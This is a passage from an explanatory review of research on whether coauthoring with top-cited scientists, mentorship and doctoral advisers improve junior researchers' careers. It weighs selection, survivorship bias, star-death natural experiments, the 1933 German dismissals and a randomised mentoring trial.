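Li and colleagues acknowledged that they could not control for top scientists attracting the best students, which they called an "ineradicable confounding factor". They still thought collaboration was the most plausible cause because the results were so consistent. But selection could explain that consistency just as well, since top scientists presumably choose promising students in all four disciplines. Differences in ability that early records do not capture could produce such a gap even if the coauthor contributed nothing.

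The number of early coauthors also complicates the comparison. A junior researcher who has published with 20 people is more likely to have had a top-cited coauthor than one who has published with three, and has more contacts for later projects. When Li and colleagues added the number of early coauthors to the matching, most results stayed similar, but those for chemistry and neuroscience became less statistically significant. Part of the apparent effect of a top-cited coauthor may therefore come from working in larger teams.

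Li and colleagues could compare people only within whole disciplines. If papers on one topic in neuroscience routinely get three times as many citations as papers on another, more of the top-cited neuroscientists will work on the more-cited topic. Juniors working on that topic will then be more likely to coauthor with a top-cited scientist, and their later papers will also get more citations. Matching on early citations removes only some of this difference, since three years is a short time to collect citations. Li and colleagues expected their results to hold within narrower fields but did not have the data to test this.

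The traits they list for matching also omit the year a career began. Teams were larger and citations more numerous for people who started in 1998 than for people who started in 1980. If the pairs mix starting years, some of the gap could come from these differences.

Li and colleagues describe their study as a test of whether a single interaction with a top scientist can change a career, but their data only record who coauthored papers. A top-cited coauthor in the first three years may well be the junior's doctoral supervisor, who provided the laboratory, the topic, the salary and years of advice. The coauthor may also be one of several hundred on a particle physics paper and may never have spoken to the junior. The average gap combines these cases, so it is a poor guide to the value of one paper with a famous scientist outside the junior's own laboratory.

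The pool also leaves out everyone who quit science. If a famous coauthor helps weaker juniors stay, those juniors lower the average of the group with top-cited coauthors, and the study understates the benefit. If prestigious laboratories instead drive out all but their strongest juniors, the group's average rises and the study overstates the benefit.

### Do juniors at less prestigious institutions gain more?

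Li and colleagues mainly emphasized their conclusion that juniors at less prestigious institutions benefit most from coauthoring with top-cited scientists. They divided the juniors into five equal groups by institutional prestige. Among juniors without a top-cited coauthor, only those in the most prestigious fifth became top-cited more often than the overall rate of 24.8%, while juniors with one exceeded that rate in every fifth.

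Li and colleagues also pointed to the rise from 15.7% to 27.2% among juniors outside the top 10% for institutional prestige, papers and citations. But not all of these juniors were at weak institutions, and they differed from other juniors in their papers and citations as well. Li and colleagues also found a large gain among juniors whose only distinction was a place at a top institution, which does not fit the idea that such juniors need famous coauthors less.

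The way Li and colleagues scored prestige causes another difficulty. An institution's score was the square root of the number of papers its researchers had published in the journals of the Nature Index, a list selected by experts. A junior's score was an average over her own and her coauthors' institutions on her papers. If a doctoral student at a small university writes a paper with a top-cited scientist at a leading one, her score rises and she may leave the least prestigious group. The juniors with a top-cited coauthor who remain in that group will often be those whose coauthor also works at a less prestigious institution. Their careers are therefore poor evidence for the recommendation to connect juniors at such institutions with the top scientists in their field.

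From this they argued that less prestigious institutions hold "vast amounts of untapped potential". Giacomo Livan, one of the study's authors, suggested to Chemistry World that summer schools and other mobility schemes would help young researchers form these relationships. They might, but the study could not detect a gain for science as a whole, because by definition only 5% of researchers can be top-cited, and each junior who enters that group keeps someone else out.

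### Early criticism and later studies

When the study appeared, Muir reported in *Researchers who collaborate with top scientists early on do better* that some researchers on Twitter had questioned its methods, including its definitions of a top scientist and a prestigious institution. The prestige score favours size, since a large university can outscore a small, excellent institute just by publishing more. Li and colleagues had checked the score against the Leiden ranking of universities and found rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, so it at least places the usual institutions at the top.

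Muir also suggested that science may have become more meritocratic since the researchers in the study began their careers. The study cannot rule that out, because anyone who started after 1998 had not yet had a twenty-year career.

Jacek Wychowaniec, a biomaterials researcher at University College Dublin, told Chemistry World that a well-known coauthor gives a competitive advantage but that other factors, including productivity, correlate with it. He also thought that knowing colleagues in the field helps because some of them will later review a researcher's papers and grant applications.

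The closest later tests use different data and definitions. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* examines how physicists' collaborations change by mid-career, so it is more relevant to independence than to the effect of a first coauthor. *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (Lietz, Jadidi and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the original question. It followed 292,443 authors who published their first computer science paper between 1970 and 2000 and, unlike the study by Li and colleagues, included those who later left.

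For each author, Lietz and colleagues recorded the highest h-index among her coauthors from the first three years of her career. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. They then predicted how many more citations each author would gain by her fifteenth year. They standardised the predictors so they could compare the sizes of the coefficients.

Having an eminent early coauthor had a coefficient of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the number of early papers and 0.91 for early citations. This supports the early-coauthor advantage in a fifth discipline, but it is less useful for forecasting. When Lietz and colleagues added this measure to their model, together with team size and the number of collaborators, the model explained only 22% of the variation, up from 21%.

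Publishing early in a top journal or conference also predicted later citations, with a coefficient of 0.19, but adding the coauthor measures reduced the coefficient to zero. Researchers who publish early in top venues evidently tend to have eminent coauthors too, and having such a coauthor was the better predictor.

Their results also help with the problem of people who quit. More than half of the computer scientists dropped out, defined as publishing nothing for ten years in a row, and having an eminent early coauthor made almost no difference to whether someone did. Among the 119,113 who stayed, the coefficient for having such a coauthor fell to 0.40, but those for early papers and early citations fell by about as much or more, to 0.45 and 0.37. So, at least in computer science, the advantage is not an artifact of excluding people who left. Lietz and colleagues did not adjust for institutional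 prestige, and they had no more information about ability than Li and colleagues.

Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023), in *Don't follow the leader*, asked how much of the advantage remains when the famous coauthor is absent. They used papers from the American Physical Society's journals, as Li and colleagues did for physics, but defined superstars much more narrowly, as the 303 physicists in the top 0.1% by h-index. "Early collaborators" wrote at least half of the papers from their first five years with a superstar. The study compared this group with "early innovators", who had neither written with superstars nor cited them, but whose early papers were in the top 10% for introducing new combinations of terms.

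Early collaborators published more than early innovators and received more citations per paper, particularly in their first ten years. When Kelty and colleagues excluded papers written with superstars, the innovators had published more, and the two groups had similar citations per paper. Kelty and colleagues concluded that working with a superstar gives early visibility but does not lead to long-term independent success.

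The test puts the early collaborators at a disadvantage because it removes a large part of their work, possibly the best part, and none of the innovators' work. The innovators are also an unusually strong comparison group, since Kelty and colleagues selected them for the originality of their early papers.

Li and colleagues had run a similar check against ordinary peers, counting only later papers without a top-cited coauthor. Juniors who had started with one still received more citations per paper. Within individual disciplines, the difference was mostly significant only for juniors who were in the top tenth on at most one early measure. The two findings are compatible, because juniors who start out with famous coauthors may do better on their own than most of their peers without doing better than the most original ones.

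## Selection: whether stronger juniors simply find stronger coauthors

The studies of the early-coauthor advantage did not directly measure juniors' ability, so selection could account for some or all of the advantage. A small example shows how large a gap selection alone can produce.

### A gap without any help from the coauthor

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 juniors, 200 are highly able. Half of the able juniors and 10% of the others write an early paper with a top-cited scientist. Later, 40% of the able juniors and 10% of the others succeed, whoever they wrote with.

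| | Able juniors | Other juniors | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a top-cited coauthor | 100 | 80 | 40 + 8 = 48 | 26.7% |
| Without one | 100 | 720 | 40 + 72 = 112 | 13.7% |

In a hypothetical case where coauthors have no effect, juniors with a top-cited coauthor still succeed almost twice as often as those without one, which is roughly the ratio in Li and colleagues' raw data. The whole difference arises because able juniors make up 56% of the first group and 12% of the second.

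The numbers are invented, so they can't show how much of the real gap comes from selection, but they are not extreme. With these numbers, half of the able juniors never get a top-cited coauthor, and nearly half of the juniors who do get one are not especially able.

### Why similar early records are not enough

Li and colleagues' matched pairs would remove this gap if early records fully revealed ability, but they reveal only some of it.

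Suppose that 60% of the able juniors in the example have a strong early record, compared with 20% of the others, and that coauthors have no influence on the record. Among juniors with strong records, 60 able juniors and 16 others have a top-cited coauthor, and 34% of them succeed. The remaining 60 able juniors and 144 others have no such coauthor, and 19% of them succeed. Comparing only juniors with similar records reduces the gap from 13.0 percentage points to 11.8. Even if the record correctly classified nine in ten juniors as able or not, a gap of 7.4 points would remain.

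Matching does so little because getting a prominent coauthor is a sign of ability. A senior scientist who takes on a student may have talked with her for an hour, read her thesis proposal or heard about her from a trusted colleague, and none of this appears in a citation database. So if two juniors have the same record, the one with the famous coauthor is still probably more able. Juniors' records are also so thin that publishing one paper a few months late could change how strong a junior looks.

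### What happens when a study covers only long careers

Li and colleagues left out people who quit science, which creates a risk of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members who remain.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 equally able juniors, one with top-cited coauthors and one without, and 20 people in each eventually succeed. If 50 of the unsuccessful juniors leave the first group because prestigious laboratories let people go quickly, and only 20 leave the second, the success rates among those who remain are 20/50 = 40% and 20/80 = 25%. The famous coauthors appear to help, although the same number of people succeeded in each group.

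The error can also make famous coauthors appear harmful when they help struggling juniors stay in science. If that help means nobody leaves the first group while 50 people leave the second, the rates become 20% and 40%.

Lietz and colleagues' findings on dropouts suggest that this problem is small in computer science. It could be larger in laboratory sciences, where a junior often depends on a senior colleague for a salary and equipment.

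### When a star collaborator dies

Better matching cannot account for ability if nobody recorded it, so economists have turned to natural experiments. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) used the sudden deaths of eminent life scientists as one.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 American scientists, about 5% of the academic life-science workforce, who stood out on at least one of seven measures, such as citations, grants, patents or early-career prizes. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 at age 67 or younger while still active in research. They used obituaries to find the causes of death and excluded 136 scientists whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57 and had each coauthored papers with an average of 47 other medical-school faculty members.

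The study followed 5,267 of these coauthors and paired nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own star coauthor was still alive. It then compared how the two groups' output changed after the death. It weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, which measures how many citations the journal's average article receives.

After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% counting only papers written without the star. The drop became statistically significant after three or four years, and output did not recover. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented death dates to the comparison group's stars and found no effect.

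A scientist does not become less able when a colleague dies, so selection can't explain this fall. The star must have been providing something. Surprisingly, the loss was measurable even though most of these collaborations were no longer active. Half of the coauthors had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was about nine years old.

However, the result is only indirect evidence about first coauthors. The study followed established faculty members, on average 24 years past their highest degree, who had lost a collaborator, whereas the juniors in Li and colleagues' study had gained one. A survivor loses her collaborator's ideas and help but keeps the skills, joint papers and contacts she gained from working together. If a senior coauthor helps mainly by teaching lasting skills early on, the student will lose little when the coauthor dies decades later,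 and the 5 to 8% loss will understate how much she benefited.

It could also overstate the gain, because a scientist who has built a research programme around a star's ideas may find them hard to replace, while a junior who never meets a star may learn just as much from someone less famous.

The loss was smaller for older coauthors and undetectable for those more than 25 years into their careers. This suggests that younger scientists depend more on eminent colleagues, but the study included very few beginners. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers appear in the data only if they later became faculty.

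### Lost ideas or lost influence?

Azoulay and colleagues wanted to know what the stars had provided to their coauthors. If it was mainly access to resources, such as help getting grants, the stars' deaths would redistribute resources among scientists but might do little harm to science. If it was mainly ideas, knowledge would be lost when the stars died.

In one test, the study compared former trainees with other coauthors. Mentors may continue to direct resources to their former students, and if that support mattered, the trainees' output should have fallen more. The study counted a coauthor as a former trainee if she had been first author, with the star last, on a paper published around the time of her degree. About 8% of the coauthors qualified.

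The estimates imply a fall of about 3% for trainees, compared with 8% for other coauthors. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of around 15% for trainees, so the study can't show whether they lost more or less than the others. It also excludes trainees who left academia before getting a faculty post, perhaps because they lacked a mentor's support.

The evidence on grants is also weak. Coauthors did not lose more when the star had recently sat on a panel that reviewed applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, but only five of the 112 stars had done so. A broader measure, the number of the star's coauthors who had sat on such panels, made no clear difference either, and neither did the size of the star's own grants or how central the star was in the network of elite scientists. Azoulay and colleagues did not test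 influence over journals and acknowledged that they could not rule it out.

They favoured lost ideas as the explanation, mainly because coauthors who shared the most research topics with the star lost much more output than the others. The paper's text puts their fall at 12.2%, but its regression coefficients imply about 17%, compared with 6 to 7% for the other coauthors. The loss was also larger when the star was among the most cited, although this difference was only marginally significant. "Accidental" coauthors, who had shared papers with the star only when both were in the middle of the author list, had no net loss.

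Azoulay and colleagues described this as a circumstantial case. One weakness is that scientists who work on the same topic as a star also apply to the same grant panels and submit to the same journals. If the star's support had been protecting them there, they would lose the most from the star's death even if no ideas were lost.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, found a similar pattern in a newer set of 63 unexpected deaths of star scientists between 1995 and 2008. They measured the distance between two scientists' expertise by comparing the journals each published in and how similarly those journals cited others. High-quality output fell significantly only among coauthors whose expertise was close to the star's. The number of papers fell among both the closest and the most distant coauthors, and fell least among those in between. They interpret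 this to mean that close colleagues lose a source of ideas, while distant ones lose a specialist whose skills they can't easily replace.

### Productive scientists and helpful ones

Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether a scientist needs to be a star to make coauthors better. He studied the deaths of 149 scientists in immunology, where authors usually thank people who helped with a paper. He measured productivity by citations and publications, and helpfulness by the thanks in other people's papers.

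Coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 16% more when a productive and helpful scientist died than when an ordinary scientist died, and by 14% more when the scientist was helpful but of average productivity. The deaths of highly productive but less helpful scientists made no distinguishable difference. Helpful scientists affected the quality of their coauthors' papers but not the number, and those who gave comments, criticism and advice mattered more than those who supplied materials or technical work.

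Acknowledgments are an imperfect measure of helpfulness, since authors may thank influential colleagues out of politeness. But such politeness would usually make productive scientists look helpful, and Oettl found that productivity alone had little effect.

The early-coauthor studies compare juniors by whether they had a top-cited coauthor, but citations reflect what a scientist has produced, not how much they help colleagues. If Oettl's findings apply to juniors, some top-cited coauthors do little for them, while a helpful but less-cited colleague may do as much as a star. Some juniors in the comparison group would then benefit too, and the gap between the groups would understate what a good senior coauthor is worth. But Oettl studied coauthors who already had a working relationship with the scientist who died, and a beginner may need basic training more than advice about ideas.

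### Who gains when a star dies

A star's death can hurt the star's coauthors without hurting the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been active before they died, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. Of the deaths, 41% were sudden and about half followed a long illness.

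After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never written with the star published about 8% more. Most of the increase came from scientists who had worked in other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a star, not because the star used control over grants or journals to exclude them. But fewer outsiders entered when the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

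This makes the earlier rejection of the influence explanation less convincing. It also suggests that a prominent coauthor could help a junior without teaching her anything, by bringing her into a group that outsiders hesitate to compete with. Her advantage would then come partly at their expense. The study doesn't measure how much any individual junior gains this way, and its authors warn against applying it to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

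### Students who lost their professors

The best evidence about trainees comes from the Nazi purge of German universities. In April 1933 the government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Within two years, the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18.3%). Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

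In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study the careers of 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Selection was a particular problem because strong students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with leading mathematicians. Graduates of the ten best departments were about twice as likely to become full professors as graduates of the others (25.0% versus 12.1%), but they may have been better students to begin with.

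Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average number of citations per professor to papers published between 1925 and 1932, so the measure changed only when professors arrived or left. The dismissed professors had been unusually productive, accounting for 47% of German mathematicians' citation-weighted publications, so many departments got much worse. Others improved on this measure because they lost professors who were below the department's average.

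He then used only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused, and compared students from the same department before and after 1933 with students from other departments over the same years. The table shows how much better students did when their department's quality was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Difference with one standard deviation higher faculty quality |
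|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the students did not choose which professors the government would dismiss, so selection can't easily explain them. Some selection may remain, because German students often changed universities and the best ones could have left the departments that had lost professors after 1933. The data also cover only students who finished their doctorates. Waldinger found that the results did not change when he excluded Jewish students, many of whom fled.

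The study measures a department's average quality, not who coauthored papers with whom. A student could have benefited from lectures, her supervisor or other students whom the professors attracted. Students with better faculty may also have had more useful references and contacts, so the results don't separate the effect of training from that of continued access.

Disruption may also explain part of the effect. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could rarely continue to supervise their students. *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010) reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most. Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation is worse than starting with a less eminent one. A student whose supervisor the regime had expelled may also have had trouble getting a chair in Nazi Germany, however good her work was.

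In Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of the local department mattered greatly for doctoral students but did not affect the productivity of professors, who depended on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. So results from one group can't simply be applied to the other. Studies of star deaths show what established scientists lose when a coauthor dies, but beginners have few coauthors elsewhere and rely mainly on local senior colleagues.

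### Recent evidence on doctoral advisers

More recent studies of advisers disagree about how much selection matters. *Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) uses professor turnover at a leading physics graduate programme to separate advisers' contribution from the sorting of students. It estimates that having a professor who is one standard deviation better raises the growth of a doctoral student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. This supports Waldinger's result in a modern laboratory science, although it comes from a single programme.

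In economics, selection seems to explain more. Van Ours and Ridder, in *Fast Track or Failure*, studied graduate students at three Dutch universities and found that those with more productive supervisors were more likely to finish. They attributed this to these supervisors attracting and selecting better students, and found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor helped in itself.

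Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, studied a much larger sample of roughly 8,000 graduates of economics and related programmes at eight elite American universities. For most of their analysis, they counted the papers that 1994 to 2017 graduates published in 137 leading journals in the six years after graduating, an average of about 1.5 each. Students with at least one adviser among the most productive 10% published 0.69 more papers than students without one. Students whose advisers' earlier students had done well also published more.

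To test whether productive advisers improve their students, Angrist and Diederichs compared averages for whole graduating classes. If the best students at Princeton choose the most productive advisers, this sorting does not change Princeton's average. But if those advisers improve their students, the average should rise when Princeton has more productive advisers.

The evidence was much weaker at this level. Advisers' own research output still predicted student success, but the success of their earlier students and the number of students they advised did not reliably predict it. When advisers with exceptionally successful former students moved to a new university, student output there hardly improved. We would expect this if selection were at work, since an adviser may have many successful students because promising students seek her out.

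These results may differ from Waldinger's partly because he studied a larger change. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics professors, whereas an elite economics department that hires one more prominent adviser already has several. The American data therefore provide little evidence about what a student gains by moving from a weak department to a strong one. That move is closer to what Li and colleagues recommended, which was to connect juniors at less prestigious institutions with top scientists.

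Angrist and Diederichs also found that students who had published with an adviser by graduation did not go on to publish significantly more than other students. This counts against the idea that a first paper with a senior colleague starts a successful career, at least in economics and over six years.

Because a student can't coauthor a paper without publishing one, the analysis also controlled for whether she had published anything before graduating, which was the strongest predictor of later output. In effect, it compared students who had published with an adviser with students who had published without one. The second group is small and unusually independent, so coauthoring with an adviser could have helped the average student even if this comparison shows no difference. If a student published early only because of her adviser, the control also removes that benefit.

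## Training: what juniors learn from senior coauthors

The mathematics students Waldinger studied did better when their departments had better professors, but he could not tell from his data what the professors had taught them. Training can explain a lasting advantage only if juniors learn something from a senior coauthor that they could not easily learn elsewhere.

### What published papers leave out

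Much of a scientist's skill lies in judgements that papers do not record. Readers of papers see the questions that worked out, but not the ones researchers dropped or why. A junior who helps a senior colleague choose the next project hears why the colleague drops some questions, before anyone knows whether the chosen project will succeed.

Readers also see only the final version of a paper, so they can't tell that an earlier draft led with a different result. Many journals keep referees' reports private, so first-time authors have to guess which criticisms need a new experiment and which need only a clearer paragraph. The hardest skill to learn by reading may be knowing when to stop, either because a result is solid enough to submit or because a failing project isn't worth continuing. Abandoned projects rarely lead to a publication, so readers seldom see those decisions.

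Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which is difficult to write down and which people usually pick up informally. Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers at Northwestern University, told Kellogg Insight in *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) that, as far as anyone knows, people pass it on most fully in person. He worried that remote work would weaken it.

Junior researchers may learn their skills from people other than their established coauthors. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that postdoctoral researchers and senior students may do more than faculty mentors to shape doctoral students' skills. The stage of training may also matter. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues,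 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more for their success than graduate mentors. But postdoctoral mentors choose among people who already have a research record, so selection could also explain this result.

### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to measure the effect of this kind of skill. They collected records on 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017, using doctoral theses and two online genealogies to identify who advised whom.

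They then grouped mentors who were similar on 11 traits, including citations, publications, number of students, number of coauthors, research topic and university rank. For traits that change over time, they matched mentors on each year from the start of their careers until one mentor in the group won a first scientific prize. They counted that mentor's students only if the students had graduated before the prize.

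Ma and colleagues assumed that mentors with equal records attract equally able students, and that a future prizewinner already has an unusual ability to do and present celebrated research. Because the mentor had not yet won, the prize could not have attracted the students or impressed their first employers. Using mentors who had already won would mix the effect of the mentor's skill with that of the prize's fame, which attracts stronger applicants and draws attention to the students' work.

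The table shows how many times more likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed. "Superstars" won a prize, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, and were in the most cited 25% of their field.

| Outcome for the student | Raw ratio | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Became a superstar | 5.4 | 1.5 |

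The raw ratios barely changed for students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, at 5.7 for prizes and 4.3 for the Academy. The adjusted figures are odds ratios, which are nearly the same as ratios of probabilities because these honours are so rare. The adjustment controls for the student's citations and whether the student had a prizewinning coauthor, among other things. Good training could produce both, so the adjustment may remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

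To check that the students were equally able, Ma and colleagues compared their first jobs. Among the future prizewinners' students, 5.1% went to universities in the top of three tiers, 64.5% to the middle tier and 30.4% to the bottom one, compared with 5.3%, 64.8% and 29.9% of the other students. The tiers are broad, though, and nearly two thirds of each group were in the middle one. IQ data from Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, also showed no difference, but its members would differ little in any case.

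For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students did worse than the other students, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 and publishing less. After that, the prizewinners' students overtook the others. Uzzi's explanation is that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while more original work takes longer to win recognition.

This slow start makes it unlikely that the future prizewinners attracted students who were better in every way, but it fits a narrower kind of selection. Colleagues may recognise a remarkable scientist long before a prize committee does, and students who like risky problems may seek out a mentor who works on them. Such students would start slowly and finish strongly even if the mentor taught them little.

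The design also removes the influence of the mentor's prize only at the start of the student's career. Students who win prizes usually do so decades later, when their mentor's prize is public and the mentor can nominate them. Ma and colleagues' regressions suggest that this kind of help may matter. If the mentor was a member of the Academy, a student's odds of election to it were about 2.1 times as high, but their odds of winning a prize were only about 1.5 times as high. Since members elect new members, a mentor in the Academy can help a former student get in without having taught them anything.

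### Students who leave their mentor's topics

Ma and colleagues found that students whose topics differed more from their mentor's were more likely to win prizes, enter the Academy and become superstars. They took this as a sign that mentors pass on general skills that students can apply to new problems. If students mainly benefited from working on a famous mentor's popular topic, those who stayed with it should have done best.

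They also found that students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less successful. As the share rises from 0 to 100%, the log odds of winning a prize fall by 1.5 according to the article's text, but by about 2.8 according to its regression table. For a student whose share rises from 10% to 20%, the odds would be 14% lower using the first figure and 24% lower using the second.

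Part of this may come from how the share is calculated. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor, then one writes five more without the mentor and the other writes 95 more. Their shares are 50% and 5%. The regressions control for the student's citation impact but not directly for the number of papers, so a low share may partly reflect a long, productive career. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the early-coauthor advantage, which concerns papers from the first three years.

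In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined whether moving away from a mentor's work benefits a mentee only up to a point. They analysed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. To measure how far each mentee had moved, they built a network of all the papers by either person, linked papers that later authors had cited together, and treated dense clusters as topics.

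Mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's research had more impact than those who stayed close or went far. High-impact scientists often began in an area that was secondary for their mentor, then developed their own topics. Ma and colleagues could not have found this peak because their models assume that the benefit of moving away rises steadily with distance.

Neither result proves that students learned portable skills. Able and confident people may be more willing to start something new, and they would probably have done well under another mentor. Xing and colleagues also included only scientists with at least 20 articles, so their data leave out people whose attempt to leave the mentor's topic ended their career early.

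### How a mentor's effect changes with age

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) asked whether students also learn how to mentor. They used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whose doctorate, to follow 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students each mathematician went on to train.

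This measure correlates fairly well with other kinds of success. Mathematicians with more students tended to publish more, and members of the National Academy of Sciences had trained many more students than other mathematicians. But someone at a university without a doctoral programme could do excellent work and still score zero.

Malmgren and colleagues compared the real genealogy with 1,000 random ones, which they made by swapping students between mentors while keeping each student's graduation year and the number of students each mathematician trained. They also ran a stricter version 1,000 times, swapping students only between mentors who had graduated in the same year. The table shows how the real students differed from what these random genealogies predicted.

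| Students the mentor trained in total | When the student graduated | Number of students the student later trained, compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Any time in the mentor's career | 37% more |
| 10 or more | First third of the mentor's career | 29% more |
| 10 or more | Last third of the mentor's career | 31% fewer |

Relative to chance, students trained early in the careers of the most prolific mentors went on to train nearly twice as many students as those trained late. This counts against the idea that students benefit mainly from a mentor's reputation, since mentors are usually best known late in their careers. It fits training better, because mentors may have less time for each student once they have many students and other duties.

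But selection could produce the same pattern if ambitious students are drawn to rising mentors and less ambitious ones to established names. Malmgren and colleagues proposed both explanations and could not choose between them. The pattern could also arise because students who graduate near the end of a mentor's career soon lose the mentor's help.

The result for mentors with fewer than three students surprised Malmgren and colleagues, who had expected students to imitate their mentors. They suggested that such mentors may give each student more attention or attract students with more aptitude for mentoring. The database may also exaggerate the effect, because people tracing their academic ancestry have more reason to add an obscure mentor whose student trained many others than one whose student trained nobody.

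Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, counted the students trained by more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students with several supervisors went on to train more students than those with one. When the supervisors had different kinds of expertise, their students were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none.

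### A randomised trial of mentoring

All these studies are observational. A randomised trial assigns mentoring by lot, so the mentored and unmentored groups differ in ability only by chance. Blau, Currie, Croson and Ginther (2010) ran one for female assistant professors in economics and reported early results in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* The American Economic Association's committee on women in the profession held workshops where small groups of junior economists discussed their work and careers with senior ones. The organisers chose participants at random from the applicants and used the rest as the comparison group.

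Five years later, the women who had attended the 2004 workshop averaged three more publications and 0.4 more federal research grants than the comparison group. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. In a 2020 follow-up covering more cohorts, the same researchers found that participants were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's 50 leading economics institutions.

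This trial is the strongest evidence that senior colleagues can improve a junior researcher's career, and the improvement did not depend on coauthorship. But the first cohort was small, and the participants already had doctorates and faculty jobs. The workshops also gave them contacts, including one another, so the trial doesn't separate the effects of the training from those of the contacts.

Studies without random assignment find smaller benefits. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* describes a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which having a mentor had a correlation of 0.19 with academic success and −0.11 with dropping out. Squaring the first figure suggests that having a mentor accounts for about 4% of the variation in academic success. These studies compare people with and without mentors, while the early-coauthor advantage mostly concerns what kind of senior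 colleague a junior had.

### Coauthorship is not mentorship

Most large studies use shared papers as evidence of contact between juniors and seniors. A 2020 dispute showed how misleading it can be to treat those papers as evidence of mentoring.

In *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations*, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan (2019) classified scientists as junior for the first seven years after their first publication and senior after that. They counted a senior scientist as a junior's mentor if the two wrote a paper together and shared a discipline and a US institution. They found 2.5 million mentor-protégé pairs in nine disciplines.

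The study measured the quality of mentorship in two ways: how many citations a year the mentors had been receiving before the first joint paper, and how many collaborators they had. It divided protégés into fifths on each measure, then compared protégés in neighbouring fifths who were matched on traits such as discipline, gender, university rank and number of mentors. The outcome was the number of citations received in five years by the protégé's later papers written without any of the mentors.

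More-cited mentors raised this number by up to 36%, and better-connected mentors by up to 7%. That looked like good evidence for training, because the mentors did not coauthor the later papers. AlShebli and colleagues also reported that protégés with more female mentors had up to 35% less impact. They suggested that women who stay in science might benefit more from male mentors, and that policies encouraging women to mentor women could hold these women back.

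*Nature Communications* published a revised version of the study on 17 November 2020, and critics objected almost at once. The revision was worded more cautiously than the preprint, which had claimed a "causal effect" on protégés' impact. The published abstract said that mentorship quality "predicts" that impact, as quoted in *Are female scientists worse mentors?* (2020) on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science.

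ALBA argued in its *Open letter to Nature Communications on article detrimental to women in science* that people write papers together for many reasons unrelated to mentoring, and that a mentor's citations do not measure how well she mentors. Garmire (2021) argued in *Mentorship is not co-authorship* that a mentor need not write a paper with the person she mentors.

AlShebli and colleagues tried to support their measure by asking a random sample of protégés whether their senior coauthors had given them advice. *Women in academia* (2020), a critique from the perspective of astronomy, pointed out that only 8.35% replied. Even if all of them had said yes, the share of the sample that received advice could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%, and people with a helpful mentor may be more inclined to answer.

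In *The causal intricacies of studying gender bias in science*, Traag and Waltman raised the problem of survivorship bias, since the study included only protégés who stayed active in research. If female mentors help more women stay in science, male mentors can appear to produce better scientists merely because more of their weaker protégés have left.

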